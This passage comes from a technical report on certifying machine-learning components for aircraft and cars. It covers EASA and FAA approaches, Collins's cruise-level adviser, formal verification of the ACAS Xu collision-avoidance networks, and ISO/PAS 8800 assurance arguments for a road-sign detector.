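| 10⁻⁵ (limit for Level C) | One in ten | 2 | 1 | 1 fewer |
| 10⁻⁵ (limit for Level C) | All | 2 | 10 | 8 more |

The system is worthwhile in the first two cases and disastrous in the third. A lower assurance level would reduce the evidence about which row of the table applies, although it would not by itself make the system fail more often. This is a serious objection to lowering the level for a learned component, because the applicant already lacks design evidence.

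The benefit is hard to measure too. Mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. At two preventable crashes per million flight hours, the developers would wait five million hours on average to see ten. They could instead study more frequent warning signs, such as badly aligned approaches, but would then have to show that fixing those prevents crashes. Pilots may also change their behavior once the system is in the cockpit. EASA's paper notes that people may trust such systems too much, and a pilot who starts flying approaches in worse weather because of the system could lose much of the benefit.

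In its September paper, EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A defender of the rule can reply that this expectation concerns the number of accidents, and that the assurance level is only a means of meeting it. That reply is fair if the estimate of the benefit is sound, so the governance board's judgment of that estimate is as important as any objective in the standard.

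Even a generous board could do little for automatic landing, because the reported rule excludes the most catastrophic conditions. The rule would mainly help functions whose failure would be hazardous, by lowering Level B to Level C. Even then, the draft ED-324 might not apply, because the committee's slides rule out its use whenever the hazard assessment gives a result above C and do not address levels that an authority later reduces.

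### How the car standards grade risk

Carmakers face the same question with different scales. ISO 26262 combines the human's role and the consequences of failure in one rating. It scores severity from S1 to S3, exposure to the driving situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (easy to control) to C3 (hard or impossible). The standard's table amounts to adding the three numbers:

| Sum | Rating |
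|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | No special safety requirements beyond normal quality management |

Automatic steering that drifts out of its lane on a highway could cause fatal injuries (S3), and cars spend much of their time on highways (E4). If most drivers could correct the drift, controllability is C2, the three numbers add up to 9 and the rating is ASIL C. Without a driver at the wheel, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault is rated ASIL D. Removing the driver therefore changes the safety rating itself, while a similar change in an aircraft would move the system along EASA's separate AI scale.

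The exposure score is a problem for learned components. If another fault matters only on snow, and snow is rare where the car is sold, the situation might score E2. With S3 and C3 the sum is 8, or ASIL B, two steps below the rating for a common situation. The lower rating makes sense for a mechanical part that works equally well in all weather. But a network has few training examples of rare situations, so the rating falls where the network is likely to be weakest.

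ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at ASIL D. For software, it requires a level of rigor instead of a target failure rate, as aviation standards do. It sets no maximum ASIL for learned components because it was not written with them in mind.

UL 4600 sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. The developer of a driverless car chooses a target, explains why it is acceptable and argues in the safety case that the car meets it. The developer may argue that the car will prevent more crashes than it causes, an argument that ED-324 excludes. But a developer can also choose an undemanding target, and UL 4600 gives an assessor no fixed scale for showing that it is too lenient.

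## Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser: a neural network accepted by the FAA

While the committee was still drafting ED-324, the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace brought the FAA a neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. There was no machine-learning standard to follow, so Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to show that this one function met the existing rules, and left general guidance for later.

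### A new version of an old function

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel rises during a flight as the aircraft gets lighter. Conventional software typically estimates how much fuel the aircraft would burn at each available altitude and recommends the one where it would burn the least. Collins's function, Recommended Cruise Level, uses a compact neural network in place of a computationally intensive algorithm, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

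The network therefore gave pilots nothing new. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a business aviation conference that the aim was to test the certification path itself, and that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, his colleague Cofer (2023) had charted possible aviation uses by complexity and criticality. He placed "optimal flight level", presumably the same function, among the simple, low-criticality uses, far from visual landing. He noted that simple functions can be built without machine learning, and that the reason to use it for them is to save memory or computing time.

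Suppose the best altitude depends on four numbers (weight, temperature, wind and speed) and engineers consider 50 values of each. A table with a two-byte answer for each of the 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations takes up 12.5 megabytes. A network with 5,000 weights of four bytes each takes up 20 kilobytes and does a short, fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, but its answers are approximate.

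### What Collins gave the FAA

Collins chose the function because a failure would do little harm. It only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision, so Collins and the FAA could treat it as Level D and concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

Level D also removes most of the conflict between neural networks and DO-178C. Cofer describes software at this level as a "black box". Developers test whether it meets its requirements, but the standard demands very little about the implementation and nothing about unintended functions. Developers don't have to trace Level D code to requirements or measure structural coverage, so the network's unreadable weights did not deprive the FAA of any evidence it would have had for a conventional program.

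Cofer thought that a learned component at this level might need a few additions: the ODD, the training data, the verification data, and a basic description of the network, such as its number of layers and the framework that trained it. Collins opened the formal process with a white paper that covered nearly the same ground. It described the network's design, intended use and ODD, the training data and how Collins had collected and curated them, and the tools and settings used in training. It also reported tests of the trained model's accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA thus received both process and product evidence, but only an outline of the design.

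The agreement took the form of an Issue Paper, which the FAA uses to settle certification questions with individual applicants when its published guidance has no answer. The approved paper, filed under special project number SP06883WI-Q, records the means of compliance for the network. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

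The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only one part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to caution, saying that until the FAA has more experience, it expects AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system.

The method has been agreed, but neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Ford, in Evans's account, reports that the adviser has entered service.

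### An algorithm that knows the answer

In a NASA presentation, Neogi (2023) listed research uses first, such as querying large databases, and then advised moving on to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the output, and a way to step in when the output is wrong. The cruise adviser meets all three conditions. Its output is especially easy to check because the algorithm the network replaces can compute the right answer for any input.

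Labeling the data this way would have been the obvious method, though Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say that Collins did so. If the old algorithm needs a tenth of a second per case, one computer can label all 6.25 million combinations in about a week. Developers could train the network on some of the answers and test it against the rest. They could also sample as many new cases as they liked from the conditions the network would meet in service. If it made no unacceptable errors in 6.25 million of these cases, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such errors below about one in two million. Daedalean could not do this for its runway detector, because every additional test image required a flight or a simulation.

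The old algorithm also serves as indirect design evidence. A reviewer cannot trace why the network recommends 35,000 feet, but can trace why the algorithm does and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's. The comparison carries over any mistake in the algorithm and does not cover inputs that the developers did not try.

Cofer lists two remedies for untested inputs, both suited to small networks. One is to round each input during flight to the nearest value in the training data, so the network receives only cases the developers have checked. The other is to test the whole ODD at high resolution.

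Engineers can also use proof. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method that Collins applied to an avionics function, which may not be the cruise adviser. Engineers divide the input space into regions and use abstract interpretation to try to prove that the network's error stays below a limit everywhere in each region. Where the proof fails, they add data and divide the region further. The invented figures below use a limit of 400 feet to show why smaller regions help.

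| Aircraft weight (tonnes) | Old algorithm's answers (feet) | Guaranteed range of the network (feet) | Largest possible error (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 61 | 35,000 to 35,300 | 34,900 to 35,500 | 500 |
| 60 to 60.5 | 35,150 to 35,300 | 35,100 to 35,400 | 250 |
| 60.5 to 61 | 35,000 to 35,150 | 34,950 to 35,250 | 250 |

The single large region fails and both halves pass, although the network is the same. The comparison is more precise over a smaller range because both the algorithm and the network vary less there. The method depends on knowing how the right answer varies within a region, which is easy when engineers have a written algorithm but seldom possible with photographs.

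Even with four inputs, the ODD takes some care to define. The usual shortcut is to take each input's range in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. But aircraft measurements depend on one another. Air at 40,000 feet is never at 30 °C, so it doesn't matter if a proof fails only there. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, by Liu, another Collins engineer, proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, the shape that a tight skin stretched around the data points would form. This excludes most impossible combinations, though it could also exclude a rare but real one that is missing from the data.

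Cofer argued that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be acceptable even at Level A, given the full learning assurance process and a justification that it has no unintended behavior. EASA and the draft ED-324 currently exclude Level A for networks of any size. Cofer's argument is reasonable for a function like this one, where developers can cover nearly the whole input space, but it doesn't extend to networks that process camera images. He expected complex networks to fail the same objectives.

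### Applications before standards

The FAA prefers to learn from projects like this one before it writes rules. Its Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance, and the FAA began writing a roadmap in May 2023, according to Trung Pham, its chief scientific adviser on AI, in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024). The FAA released the 31-page roadmap on 24 July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first, The Air Current reported.

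In this roadmap, the FAA traces the difficulty to systems that get their abilities "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that normally guide a design. The document sets seven principles. The FAA wants to:

- work within the existing aviation system and add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short
- require assurance that AI is safe, and preferably a gain in safety or efficiency
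- avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with designers and developers
- distinguish learned systems from learning ones
- proceed in small steps, beginning with uses of low criticality
- gain experience first where the risk is lower, for example on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights
- rely on standards that industry committees write by consensus

The FAA will begin with learned systems, which stop changing before they enter service, rather than learning systems, which continue to adapt in use. Designers can assess a learned system once, as part of the ordinary approval of the design. Ford likewise says that Collins freezes its model after training, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable, although the network will also repeat its mistakes.

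A maker may record data in service and train an improved version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, according to a passage from the roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, said at the conference where Ford spoke that he hoped for periodic updates without full recertification. The FAA's rule adds little work for a cruise adviser, since developers can rerun the comparison with the old algorithm, but for an obstacle detector they would have to repeat much of the testing on images.

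Industry likes the first principle best. AIA, the trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, argued in a 2026 policy statement that equivalent functions should meet the same safety requirements whether or not they use machine learning. Ford likewise says that Collins verifies a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, regardless of how it is implemented. That is a sound rule for setting requirements, but different implementations can need different evidence to show that they meet the same requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of machine learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

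EASA and the FAA differ less than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. EASA wrote its objectives first, but it also handles early applications individually, through special conditions and similar documents. The larger difference is in what a second applicant can learn. Any company can read EASA's concept papers, while the FAA writes an Issue Paper to answer one applicant's question. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed policy papers on common uses, so that other applicants know what to expect.

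### Six properties of the finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that determine whether it can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to set requirements for each characteristic and then supply evidence about the deployed system. The requirements for a cruise adviser in the table are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement |
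|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data | Within 300 feet of the old algorithm in 99.9% of cases |
| Behavior | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | A recommendation inside the ODD, and none outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An average error below 100 feet on new cases |
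| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence in the figure for expected error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change of 100 kg in weight moves the answer by less than 50 feet |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid input values | Data in every cell of the ODD |

The last row concerns the data, and the others describe the model's performance. EASA asks for much the same measurements under its objectives on performance, generalization, stability and data, so an applicant could reuse many of the results.

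The FAA's definition of unintended behavior covers only outputs for inputs outside the ODD, but a network can also make errors inside it. The reflective blanket that a cargo-hold detector mistakes for a fire met every declared condition. Under the FAA's definition, that false alarm is intended behavior with a large error, and an applicant would find it only if the test data included such blankets. Cofer uses "unintended behavior" more broadly, to include unexpected outputs for inputs that fall between the training points.

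### The quarrel over ED-324

The FAA objects that the draft ED-324 emphasizes how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the model they deploy. EASA wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking, and insists that it keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, cover learned components from end to end, and reflect experience from a wide range of real projects.

SAE International and EUROCAE came closest to replying in August 2025, when they presented the draft at an FAA meeting on Pham's invitation. Their slides do not mention the objection, but they call the approach performance-based and describe system-level requirements that guide performance and data quality as well as process. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers must check, after integration, that the deployed model has kept the trained model's performance. So the draft does require tests of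 the finished product, and the disagreement is about how much weight to give those tests.

The FAA's position resembles Littlewood and Strigini's criticism of conventional software standards. Two teams can follow the same process with equal care and produce networks of different quality, and only measurement can show which is better. DO-178C, which the FAA accepts, also regulates development, but its process produces a design that people can inspect.

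The committee can answer that a low error rate means little if near-copies of the test images were in the training set, or if the people who labeled them made systematic mistakes, and that only development records can rule this out. The problem is less serious for the cruise adviser, because a reviewer who doubts the result can generate new cases and run the old algorithm on them without relying on Collins's records. A reviewer of a runway detector has no such independent source of correct answers. The FAA's first case therefore favors its own view and does little to settle the argument for vision components.

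### Waiting for the first approvals

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Forecasts of the first approvals have tended to slip. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected PilotEye, the traffic detector it was developing with Avidyne, to be certified by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA's first formal approvals were still expected by the end of that year.

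General guidance has moved slowly too. In July 2026, the FAA and EASA were still developing it, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. A June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, though its research had ended in September 2024.

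The delay matters to companies that sell the same equipment on both sides of the Atlantic. Both agencies accept DO-178C, so a maker can use one body of evidence for conventional software with both. They have no common method for neural networks, so a maker may have to satisfy EASA's objectives and the FAA's six properties separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would pay for the duplicate work, warn that it could make some useful functions uneconomic. They propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US-EU safety agreement, under which each agency could accept the other's findings on a learned component before the two have a common standard.

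## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained network

Collins could check its cruise adviser against the algorithm that the network replaced. Researchers have a similar reference for a far more dangerous function, keeping aircraft from colliding. They have gone beyond testing and proved mathematically that, for some ranges of inputs, a network never gives specific wrong answers.

### A table too big for the aircraft

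Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a family of systems intended to replace TCAS, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

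The designers computed when to turn instead of writing rules for it. They modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each situation leads to the next partly by chance and partly through the action chosen. A computer then calculated the expected cost of each advisory in each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and stored these costs in a table. Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In flight, the system looks up the costs of the five advisories and issues the one with the lowest.

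The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a horizontal table thinned by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost separation. Each network takes the other five numbers, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and returns five scores. Its 13,305 weights and constants take up about 53 kilobytes, so all 45 networks fit in less than 3 MB. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) explains that the training penalty was higher when a network's best advisory differed from the table's.

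The table gives a reviewer a reference answer for every situation it lists. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of situations where it advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Overall agreement could still be high. For example, if 95% of situations needed no turn, a network that agreed with the table in 98% of those and 58% of the rest would agree with it 96% of the time.

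These figures count a weak left in place of a strong left as an error, just like a turn in the wrong direction. The networks also date from an early prototype, so later changes to the table may explain part of the gap.

### Ten properties and ten days of computing

A comparison with the table covers only the situations it lists, but a network accepts any value in between. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that checks the whole range at once. An engineer specifies a property, such as "if the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never clear of conflict", with exact limits for each input. The program then searches for an input within those limits that breaks the property. If it exhausts every possibility without finding one, it has proved the property for the entire range. Earlier tools of this kind had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden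 neurons, while each ACAS Xu network has 300.

Katz and colleagues tried ten properties. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to a single one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the highest cost | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
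| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
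| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The searches that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The most useful result was that property 8 failed. The program found a situation, with the intruder behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues later confirmed that the table itself satisfies property 8, so the mistake came from the network.

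Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may rate "clear" as the worst choice even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behavior acceptable and the property too strict. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) nonetheless counts 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe because they break at least one property that applies to them. Most of that count must come from property 2, so it depends largely on one disputed requirement.

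### A proof by hand

The neurons in these networks apply a rule known as ReLU, for rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method is to track the range of each value through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where both neurons output 0.5 at once. The first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

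A neuron is "on" if it passes its value through and "off" if it returns 0. The engineer can get an exact answer by treating each combination of on and off neurons separately.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0.5 only | 0 | 0 |

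The formula is a straight line within each case, so its largest value is at one end of the range. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the engineer had asked whether y stays below 0.4, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95, where y is 0.45.

The same reasoning applies to a network with five inputs, except that each case is a region with flat sides instead of a line segment. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) verifies the ACAS Xu networks this way, moving from region to region and solving a standard optimization problem in each.

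### Why the cases multiply

Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

A solver can usually skip most of the cases. If x lies between 0.6 and 1 in the small example, the bounds alone show that the first neuron is on and the second is off, so neither needs splitting. Reluplex uses such bounds repeatedly. It also lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, and tries to repair the mismatch before splitting the neuron into two cases. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether the rest were on or off. Property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network on average. By contrast, Gurobi, a leading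 commercial optimization program, solved three of eight simpler test problems almost at once but failed to finish the other five within four hours, because those required splitting.

Proof time depends on the size of the input range as well as the size of the network, because a wider range leaves more neurons undecided. In another test, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the advisory stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a given input. For one chosen input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1.

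Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest that still includes ACAS Xu networks. Its rules limit the total time for any set of problems to six hours, though the contest uses different hardware from the 2017 study and may pose different questions. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits cases where necessary. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now a worked example of the task for users of the company's commercial software.

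How large a network these programs can handle depends on the question. The contest includes problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. At least four teams entered tools for it, though those tools did not necessarily solve the problems. For image networks, the usual question is whether small changes to one particular picture can change the network's answer. For the largest networks, one team used a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Proofs over a wide range of operating conditions are still realistic mainly for networks with a few inputs and hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, neurons. Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

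### Storing the network's mistakes

Proving ten properties does not show that a network always gives the same advisory as the table. A "safety net" tries to guarantee this by correcting the network wherever it is wrong. After training the network, developers run it on every situation in the table and save each one it gets wrong, with the right advisory, in a small correction table. In flight, the system rounds the measurements to the nearest situation in the original table and checks the correction table first. If the situation is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

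Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, the second of which is modeled on ACAS Xu. Members of the same group had earlier divided the operating conditions of VerticalCAS into cells. They used the same data for training and testing, which breaks a rule of ordinary machine learning but is reasonable here because the network only has to memorize a finite list, and they check every item on it.

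| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of memory on a current flight computer. On a desktop processor, both return a result in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the real system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues tried many network designs and found that three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. The design affects only how much memory the system needs, because the table corrects every mistake the network makes.

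They argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives by construction. For the objective on generalization bounds (LM-04), it replaces a statistical estimate with an exact result: the combined system makes no errors on any listed situation. This is a strong argument, stronger than any available for a runway detector. But it holds only because the system rounds every input to a listed situation before passing it to the network, a remedy Cofer also suggested for small networks. The rounding can be coarse. HorizontalCAS lists directions 9 degrees apart, so it treats an intruder 4 degrees off the nose as dead ahead. It lists distances of 1,500 and 2,000 feet but none in between, so it treats an intruder at 1,700 feet as one at 1,500. The original system interpolates between entries instead. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu avoided the problem by proving agreement over whole boxes of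 inputs, but only at one vertical time and one pair of speeds.

Christensen and colleagues also claim to meet EASA's objectives on stability and robustness. That claim seems too strong, because checking that each listed advisory is correct does not show what happens when sensor noise moves a measurement back and forth across the boundary between two advisories.

Scale is another problem. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have about 1.2 billion situations per network. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, the 40 networks would need about 168 million corrections. At 21 bytes each, enough for five inputs and an advisory, the corrections would take up 3.5 GB, nearly as much as the 4 GB they give for the original. The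 share of errors would probably fall on a finer grid, since neighboring situations usually call for the same advisory, but nobody has shown by how much.

Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They compressed each of the five 944 MB ACAS Xu tables to less than 3 MB using binary decision diagrams, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that share identical branches. The compressed tables reproduce every advisory exactly, but they keep only the winning advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when several intruders are nearby. The final safety nets have the same limitation because their networks also learned only the winning advisory.

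According to Boniol and colleagues, the operational system still uses the tables, so the networks remain a research case. Because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, as Christensen and colleagues warn, both EASA's current limits and the draft ED-324 would probably exclude a network from this function, even with a safety net.

### What a proof can be about

A proof is product evidence. Within its range, it is stronger than any test because it holds for every input, including those nobody thought to try. Unlike the statistical margins for Daedalean's detectors, it does not depend on how often each input occurs. A reviewer who accepts the proof need not trust the training data or the people who collected it.

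The reviewer does have to trust the verifier. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. The competition's organizers also expect mistakes, since they award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. The proof applies only to one exact set of weights. If engineers convert the network to 8-bit integers for the aircraft, they have to prove the property again or show that the conversion cannot break it.

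A proven property may also guarantee less than it seems to. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying toward each other at 960 feet per second or more each. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out an absurd advisory at the last moment, but it does not show that the system told the aircraft to turn in time. Its input range is about one 40-millionth the size of property 7's. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* fairly describes the ten properties as a sanity check. Proving that aircraft following the advisories will not collide also requires a model of how they move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

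Someone must also decide whether the properties are right. Boniol and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu tables themselves violate properties 1, 2, 5 and 7, and ask whether the tables or the properties should be treated as correct. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which their diagrams do not store. They found violations of 5 and 7 only in tables where the previous advisory was not "clear", whereas Katz and colleagues had stated those properties for networks where it was "clear". The question still matters, because proving that a network satisfies a property is of little use if the property is wrong.

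Engineers can at least write the requirements for ACAS Xu mathematically, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera network receives only the brightness of each pixel, and nobody can express "this image contains a pedestrian" as limits on those values. Engineers can prove narrower statements, such as that every box the network draws lies inside the image, but these do not show that it finds the pedestrian.

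That leaves the local proofs that the MLEAP project examined, each covering small changes to one photograph. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, allowing each of the 4,096 values to move up or down by up to two steps covers about 10²⁸⁶³ different images. A person would see them all as the same photograph, and the next frame, with the pedestrian one step further across the road, would almost certainly not be among them. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof may still succeed, and would then show that the network misses the pedestrian in all the others.

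## ISO/PAS 8800: arguing that a car's object detector is safe enough

A carmaker cannot prove that a camera network finds every stop sign, so it needs another way to show that the network is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, calls for an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI parts of a vehicle.

### Faults, shortfalls and their causes

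ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this topic the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). If an automatic emergency brake mistakes a steel plate on the road for a stopped car, the brake has a "functional insufficiency" and the plate is its "triggering condition". Developers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know of them and whether the function handles them safely. They correct the function to handle the known dangerous scenarios or exclude those scenarios, then test on roads and in simulation to find others they had not thought of.

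A network that detects stop signs can fail in either way:

| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A memory error changes one of the weights | ISO 26262 |
| The network misses a sign in heavy rain | ISO 21448 |
| The network misses the sign because its training set contained few images of heavy rain | ISO/PAS 8800, which looks for the cause in the data |

The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a causal model that connects such weaknesses to their sources. Developers use this causal model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures to reduce the risk. The document also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. One example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The older standards still cover hazard analysis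 for the whole vehicle.

ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full international standard, and with less consensus, when an industry needs guidance early. Within six years, ISO must convert the PAS into a full standard or withdraw it. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and a full standard in several parts is at an early stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal to publish the general requirements as another PAS.

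### From missed signs to a score for the model

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies most of the specification's lifecycle to a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector cleans up each camera image, draws boxes around possible signs and labels each box. Other software combines the results with data from other sources, tracks objects and decides what the car should do.

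The requirements start with the vehicle. A safety analysis under ISO 26262 sets the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and the number it expects to pass turns this into an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's architect decides how many of those frames need a correct detection. The architect also works out how far away the car must see the sign, from its top speed and its braking on a bad road. The example gives only the results, not the figures behind them:

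| Safety requirement | What the detector must do |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames taken within 80 meters of it |
| SR2 | Report no stop sign where none exists, in more than 99% of frames |
| SR3 | Place the sign within 1.2 meters of its true position |

A car that brakes comfortably, at 3 meters per second squared, can stop within the 80 meters from speeds up to about 22 meters per second (√(2 × 3 × 80)), or 49 mph. At higher speeds, it would need to brake harder or detect the object earlier.

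SR1 and SR2 also depend heavily on the software that combines the frames. At 30 frames per second, a detector that reports a false sign in 1% of frames does so 18 times a minute, so the car must ignore isolated detections. A detector could also meet SR1 while missing one sign in twenty completely, because detecting the other 19 in every frame makes it right in 95% of frames. Developers therefore have to count missed signs as well as missed frames, as with the No Entry signs in Pai's example.

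Developers then turn the three requirements into one they can test the model against. Hawkins requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. A further requirement is that the score must hold across four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, and three levels each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

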